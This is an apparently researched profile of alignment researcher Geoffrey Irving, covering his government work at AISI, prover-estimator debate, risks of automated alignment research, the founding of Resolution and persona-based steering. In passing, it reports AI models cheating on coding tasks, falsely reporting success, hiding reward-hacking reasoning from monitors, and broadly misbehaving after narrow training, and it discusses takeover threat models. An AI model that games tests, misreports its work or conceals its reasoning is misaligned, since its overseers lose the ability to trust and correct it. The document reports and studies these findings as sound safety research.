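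AISI also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and belongs to a network of similar institutes. Irving told Cognitive Revolution that this diplomatic work aimed to get governments "onto the same page" about risks and did not yet go further. The companies' cooperation was also still voluntary. Nearly two years after he joined to work on coordination, AISI contributed mainly by sharing information, which he thought would matter if governments later decided to act.

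### Why safeguards might fail together

Labenz described the usual plan for AI safety as stacking several leaky layers of defence and hoping they don't all leak in the same place. Irving said that current techniques would not reach many nines of reliability (engineers often call 99% two nines and 99.9% three). The companies plan to deal with loss of control by using practical training methods and a lot of monitoring until AI itself can help find better safety methods. Irving thought this plan would achieve a couple of nines at most, and that nobody could be confident it would work until it had.

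Layering safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single safeguard.

Irving thinks training could push the failures towards the second case. When developers notice bad behaviour, they train the model to stop, which removes the problems their methods can detect and leaves the ones that all those methods miss. He also sees many apparently separate problems, such as flattery and deception, as forms of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. These problems could all get worse at once when the model's work becomes too hard for people to judge.

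Labenz pointed out that AI systems' abilities are very uneven, so it seems odd to expect one to break through every defence at once. Irving answered by comparing this to Go, where the best players have different strengths that decide games between them, but any of them would beat him every time, even if he started with nine extra stones. As a student, he wrote a program to play a board game. He kept winning as he let it look further ahead, until he added a couple more turns and it started beating him every time.

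These examples show that a gap in ability can suddenly make every defence useless, but they don't show how likely this is with AI. Irving told Labenz that people who feel sure ordinary methods will fail are overconfident, because training might settle into a pattern in which good behaviour reinforces itself. He declined to put a probability on catastrophe because he was a civil servant. He remained fairly optimistic that alignment has a solution, though people might not find it in time.

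### His verdict on government

Shortly before he left, Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute had been his favourite job so far. It was the first organisation he had worked in where almost everyone took AI seriously and was trying to make the world better. He still stood by both of his original reasons for joining.

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He now calls that view "a bad take". Some work is easiest inside a company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or research that needs complete access to the internals of the strongest models. But people there can easily come to believe that this is the only important work. He thinks that belief, along with company culture and some groupthink, has left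 the companies with a narrow range of safety strategies.

In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that working in government had three advantages. The first was closeness to national security agencies, which know things about the risks that other people do not. The second was closeness to policy, since working directly on how governments coordinate requires being inside one. The third was access to other governments, which sometimes listen only to governments. AISI could present its own findings together with those of METR and Apollo, two independent groups that test AI systems, and governments listened more than they would have to the two groups alone.

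He also found AISI less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, although it became more bureaucratic as it grew. AISI's influence on decisions is harder for an outsider to judge. He mentions the Seoul wording and the wide attention to AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, but says a lot of the work happened behind the scenes.

### Should safety researchers leave AI companies?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies are making a mistake and should move to government. His main argument is that the companies already have a lot of safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government body or nonprofit that has only a few. He thinks some should clearly leave, though it would probably be bad if everyone did.

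He expects researchers to object that they are the only ones pursuing an important line of work. He thinks they should "blur" their picture of themselves a little, because a safety researcher usually knows enough to advise a government on many subjects, and their company would probably continue some of their work after they left.

Diminishing returns alone can't show where a researcher would do more good, because the two kinds of job may have very different value to begin with. The next recruit at a company with a hundred safety researchers may do more good than the next recruit at a government with ten, if that person can change how the company trains a model that millions of people use. How easily the company could replace that person also matters.

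People who choose to work at companies often do so for this kind of access. The careers nonprofit that interviewed Irving argues in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* that some company jobs may be among the best for reducing risk, because so much important safety, governance and security work happens there. This includes protecting powerful models from theft, which is hard to do from outside. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had potential funders for a new nonprofit and also considered a university post, but he explains in *Career update* that he chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have the most near-term impact at a company that trains large models.

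Joe Carlsmith is a harder case for Irving's argument because the two agree about so much. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He writes that the solution in principle is to make sure nobody builds it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He still went to Anthropic, for a job nobody could do in the same way from outside. If he left, someone else would help design Claude's character, so his staying is worthwhile only if that person would do it worse.

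Several readers worried about how the job would affect Carlsmith's judgement. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a decision to put safety first could cost them a lot of money. Carlsmith acknowledges the conflict and plans to accept the shares for now, partly because he could give some of the money away. One commenter recalls an argument that friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably bias a person more than the shares do. That argument is close to Irving's complaint about groupthink, though it applies to AISI as well.

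Some people also stay because they think their company is more responsible than its rivals and that making it stronger is therefore good for the world. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* points out that this cannot be true of every company.

Irving's argument works best for experienced researchers with broad knowledge whose colleagues could continue their projects. AISI also has the most trouble hiring these people, while it finds talented junior staff much more easily. The argument is weak for someone like Carlini or Carlsmith, whose work depends on being where the models are trained.

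### Superintelligence in two to three years

While he was a civil servant, Irving would not discuss exact AI timelines in public. By June 2026 he could, and he told 80,000 Hours why he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. He considers this the most likely single outcome, though not necessarily more than 50% likely.

Irving is most uncertain about whether AI will become good at fuzzy tasks, such as making plans towards a vague goal, and not only at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. He expects the fuzzy skills to lag, but not by years. He believes companies already train models on other models' judgements of their work, though he has not worked at a company during this period. Companies can also see which tasks customers struggle with, then buy or generate data to fill the gaps. As AI gets better at producing such data,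 this process can speed up.

Reed, his interviewer, saw a tension between this forecast and Irving's distrust of generalisation. If each new skill needs its own data, AI might take ten years to learn to run a company or an election campaign. Irving agreed that it could, but he thought that planning skills learned in software would carry over to some extent, and that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend could find or make much of the missing data. He admitted that he might overrate the breadth of software and research skills because he is a researcher himself. He knew of no public measure of progress on fuzzy tasks, though he wished there were one, so his forecast depends heavily on a trend he could not look up. He said he hoped the forecast was wrong.

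Irving expects capabilities to improve even if alignment does not. Suppose that 20% of attempts to train a superintelligent model produce a weak model, and another 20% produce a misaligned one. Developers will eventually notice that a model is weak and train another. But a misaligned model might take over the world, leaving no chance to try again.

### Slowing down

Reed asked when the right time to slow AI development would be. Irving said "now," and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He wants governments to work on several measures at once. Any country can build defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks without waiting for the others. Governments could also arrange a pause of at least a few months just before a company trains a very dangerous model, or negotiate a longer slowdown by treaty.

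Even a short pause could help with alignment, because the methods that work may be slower than the ones that don't, perhaps two to ten times slower. A company in a close race could not easily accept that slowdown, but a little government pressure on all the companies might be enough to get them to accept it.

Irving thinks that an agreement among fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown. They would include the heads of AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. This would be harder than it sounds, because each of them would need to know that the others were keeping their word. He suggested technical monitoring, with audits and inspections for a full treaty, and said people would have to accept rules that affected some companies more than others. He was undecided about whether to restrict research, chips or the release of new models.

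Irving thought that if one company took a stand and slowed down alone, it might bring such an agreement much closer. But he said none of the company chiefs wanted to hear this and that they would consider only joint steps. He saw some merit in their position but also called it "very convenient".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has given a more detailed answer, which a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's post. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve. It might persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. Irving is more hopeful that stopping would persuade them, but neither has much evidence, because both are guessing how other people would react.

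Irving told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown would not stop progress, and he worried that superintelligence might still arrive before long. He was less sure that a slowdown was achievable, because it depends on political will and on which policies people are ready to consider. He admitted that waiting would delay stronger models, which could do more things better and probably more cheaply. But he thought people had barely begun to use the models they already had, and he expected them to keep getting more out of those models even if companies stopped training new ones for ten years. He would rather have that time to work on alignment and other risks than gamble on going ahead without it.

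## Back to alignment theory, 2025–2026: new debate protocols and the founding of Resolution

While still at AISI, Irving went back to obfuscated arguments, the problem that had stopped the physics debates at OpenAI. AISI formed an alignment team, which in May 2025 set out what debate could contribute to a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes debate as the training signal, rewarding a system for doing what people want. For this to work, the human judges must give good answers, training must explore widely enough, and someone must solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Even then, the sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake is a disaster. Irving worked on obfuscated arguments with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind.

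### Prover-estimator debate

In the original game, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw in Alice's argument, even when he is sure that there is one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his numbers. The game runs like this:

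1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into a few subclaims that support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. Alice splits it in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for its parts.
5. If Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If she got the direction wrong, she pays him.
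6. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last small claim directly, and that verdict settles the final payment.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He can still insist that Alice's overall claim is false, much as someone can be sure that a raffle has a winner and still bet against every ticket. Alice has to choose a subclaim where Bob is badly wrong. Nine times out of ten she will choose a true one, where he is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains very little.

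Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that if Alice is dishonest in this game, there is always a Bob with comparable computing power who can hold her average winnings close to zero. The proof constructs him by playing Alice against herself and adjusting Bob's probabilities until she can't tell them from the truth. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, provided she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. A Bob who lies at the start must either tell the truth later or face the human judge, and either way his probabilities become inconsistent. Because later rounds are worth more, Alice then wins back more than she has lost.

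An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρ* × ε

where a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to fail, which gives a *ρ* of 4. If each of those studies has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors occur together in the worst possible way. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 10, and the method then loses its cost advantage over simply writing out the whole argument for a judge.

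This definition replaces an earlier definition of stability that caused an error in a previous version of the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The revised paper is dated July 2026.

The guarantees also require a lot of computation. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the computation Bob needs by more than eight, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The reward that honesty guarantees shrinks with every round. With a *ρ* of 4 and a debate five levels deep, it is about one four-thousandth of the maximum reward in the final round, which would be a weak training signal.

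In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the method, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) leave open whether most questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a human judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both sides have the same heuristics and similar computing power, as when they are copies of one model; the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger than Bob.

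Beth Barnes, who had run the physics debates, admired the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. A judge could always stay safe by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognising which of these are honest, and prover-estimator debate also rejects honest arguments if they are unstable. Barnes seems right. The method replaces the risk of being fooled with the risk of getting no answer, which improves safety only if developers are willing to go without the answer.

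### Debate experiments

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long reading passages. A stronger model stood in for the human judge. The training didn't work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

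Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory, but they call the failure structural rather than a result of using small models. Their experiment can't show that, because models that cannot write sensible subclaims never get as far as hiding a flaw in them. They are still right on the broader point that the theorem does not guarantee ordinary training will find the honest strategy, even though it is the best one.

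Simpler forms of debate have done better, at least with people as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, whose accuracy improved after they followed a debate. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer (51.25% before, 48.75% after). When weaker language models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to decline. The results are therefore mixed for the original proposal, which needed a model to stand in for the human judge in most training games.

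Other work with AI judges is more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) both report the findings stated in their titles. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback instead of human ratings. The reward-hacking study leaves tasks that no program can score automatically, where debate would be most useful, for future work. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, as Irving's 2018 claim about lying would predict. But their arguments could be more elaborate and of higher quality when they argued the other side, which is a problem if a judge rewards polish.

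These debates may be too short to reveal obfuscated arguments, the failure that worries Irving most, because such arguments need many steps to hide a flaw. He told 80,000 Hours that models become much less accurate after a few turns of debate, while people can debate for hours and trade dozens of points. Irving has also said that most experiments since the physics debates were too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would like experiments to test whether judges get the right answer almost every time, a much harder test than beating a baseline.

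AISI also tried to bring more researchers into the field. In August 2025, Irving's team announced the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme whose research areas include cognitive science.

### The disagreement with Amodei

Methods like debate would matter less if good behaviour carried over to stronger models. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, argued around 2018 or 2019 that it would if a model were trained on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled up. Irving recalls the two of them sketching the question on blackboards at OpenAI. Irving expects something to shift once models pass the level that people can supervise, and all the evidence so far comes from below that level. Sparrow's racist poems are one reason he doubts that good behaviour will carry over.

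Reed, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, pointed out that superhuman Go programs have caused no catastrophe. Irving answered that a program trained only to beat one weak opponent quickly becomes a bad Go player. It learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. He has noticed the same thing in his own game after too many matches against weak players. An AI trained on the approval of a person who can't follow its work may likewise learn tricks that win that person's approval.

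Reed later used the example to argue the opposite, which is probably the best reply to it. The Go program ends up weak, and if poor supervision produces weak systems, AI progress should stall near the human level before it becomes dangerous. Irving agreed that this is one of the arguments against his short timeline, but he thinks developers can overcome the problem. By his account, a version of AlphaGo once looked superhuman when it played against itself but lost easily to a human, and DeepMind then fixed it. He has warned that developers may not get a second chance with a misaligned superintelligence.

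Capabilities are also easier to test. Anyone can check whether a program runs, but people have no such test for whether a very capable model has good intentions. The argument is weaker if misalignment appears early, in small ways that developers can fix. Reed noted that companies have still been able to correct models that already exceed people at some tasks. Irving takes only limited comfort from this, because released models still reward hack even though companies have tried hard to stop it.

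Reed also raised an argument from Rohin Shah, a former DeepMind colleague of Irving's. Shah argues that companies will mostly train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for taking over the world to be useful, so models won't learn to attempt it. Irving thinks this is completely wrong. He argues that a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, and that a model good at correcting its own errors could string them together.

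*Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), a Resolution post by Irving and David Africa, contains some of the best evidence for Amodei's side. It cites an experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, who added a small amount of training in traits such as honesty. The model improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests that differed from its training. Training on health conversations alone reduced reward hacking and deception. This generalisation is impressive, but it comes from models whose behaviour people can still check.

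### Why automated research could mislead

AI companies hope to hand more and more alignment research to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., May 2026), on which Irving is last author, argues that this could go catastrophically wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps study the next. The research produces an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new model to work, and it helps assess its successor.

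Some parts of this research are easy to check, such as whether an experiment's code runs. Much of it depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as whether an honesty test reveals anything about how a model will behave in the world. Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce research that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might, for example, name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

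Correct research can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a model is safe, and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten are undermined, and anyone who counted them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Using AIs as researchers makes this worse because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots.

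Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. In alignment, researchers might not discover such a mistake until a dangerous model has been released.

Bowkis and his co-authors see two ways to train agents for work that people judge badly, and neither is ready. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can judge the harder work. Or they could use scalable oversight, but existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. The corrected prover-estimator theorem allows for correlated errors, but it still assumes that everyone knows how the pieces of evidence support the conclusion,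 which researchers often disagree about.

The paper describes how automation could fail but does not estimate how likely this is. A later experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), tested AI researchers on ten known problems, with 28 experienced human researchers for comparison, and found that the AI researchers could reduce these problems. Public benchmarks or automated tools could measure all ten, so the result does not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned about research that is harder to score.

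### Resolution

Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and returned to the San Francisco Bay Area. In June he and several colleagues launched Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. The founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies AI using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how models change during training. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics for this work. The founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

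According to Resolution's launch post, the founders want reasons for confidence in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligence. They know of no approach that is likely to succeed alone, so they are pursuing several, including scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory. They hope one field will fill gaps in another. For instance, they point out that debate is useless if its safe outcome exists in theory but training never reaches it. Guan and Hou ran into this difficulty, and learning theory might show when training can reach that outcome.

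Irving explained the emphasis on theory to 80,000 Hours. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, so companies study the strongest models they have. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce one expected obstacle, or write down a mathematical model of the future system. He says the companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. Theory also suits automation, since a computer can check an AI mathematician's proofs and give it clear feedback. The founders want to prove that a training method works under stated assumptions, and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove that a real neural network is safe.

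Resolution's work will need a lot of computing power. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is initially Resolution's only funder.

The founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. They also want to avoid the narrow range of safety strategies that Irving sees inside companies, where urgent work on current models tends to pull people away from anything else. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate negative results, as complexity theorists celebrate the known barriers to solving their most famous problem, P versus NP.

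They admit that independence has disadvantages. Companies have better access to models, stronger security and a clearer view of how training works. The most advanced models may stay unavailable to outsiders for long periods, and companies may refuse to share them with a group that lacks strong security. Resolution may also take experienced researchers whom smaller organisations need, and it does not plan to train people early in their careers. These disadvantages matter less for discovering an idea than for showing that it works at full scale, which will require cooperation from the companies Resolution wants to be free to criticise.

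### Steering many traits at once

Resolution is also betting on personas, the characters a model can take on. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had thought much less about personas at OpenAI. People's traits are correlated, so someone's opinion on one political issue often predicts their opinions on others. A model trained on human writing learns these patterns.

Researchers have found surprisingly strong effects of this kind. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising dictators. In another experiment, a model that had been given a preference for owls generated training data with no apparent connection to owls, and a second model trained on that data developed the same preference.

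Africa and Irving hope to use such correlations. Nobody can choose the right value for each of a model's trillions of parameters, but if about a thousand dimensions describe how its traits vary together, developers might be able to find a good combination and steer towards it. The figure of a thousand is a guess, and they do not believe a single dimension separates good models from evil ones.

Training could move bad behaviour somewhere nobody is looking. In work that Africa and Irving cite, researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed reward hacking, and the model learned to hide that reasoning and kept hacking. Africa and Irving therefore favour light training that leaves developers able to observe the model. Personas learned from human writing are also human-level, so they must change in some way as a model becomes superintelligent. Africa and Irving want personas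 to provide a roughly honest starting point, and scalable oversight to keep the model honest from there. They would prefer debate methods that work even with dishonest models, but they plan as if they won't fully get them.

### Can Resolution automate its own research safely?

Resolution's plan relies on the kind of automation that Irving warns about in his own paper. In the launch post, the founders cite the paper and say they are not confident that automation will work in time. Their main defence is to test ideas with both proofs and experiments, so that each can catch errors the other misses.

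Proofs remove one of the problems raised in the paper, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument looks to people. But a proof checker can't check whether the definitions describe real AI systems, and the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The mistake in the prover-estimator theorem came from a definition. A proof checker could have shown that the original proof failed, but people would still have had to decide whether the new definition of stability fits the arguments that AI systems will make.

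The work on personas is more exposed to the risk that papers sharing an assumption could all fail together. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, a theory in which training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned. Africa and Irving use the same theory to explain why traits are correlated, though they treat it as an open question and want to test whether a model can also act in ways that bypass its persona.

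Automation seems safest when Resolution uses it to look for obstacles. If AI researchers wrongly conclude that a method fails, the result is mostly lost time, and other people can try the method again. But if they wrongly conclude that it works, a company might rely on it to train a superintelligence.
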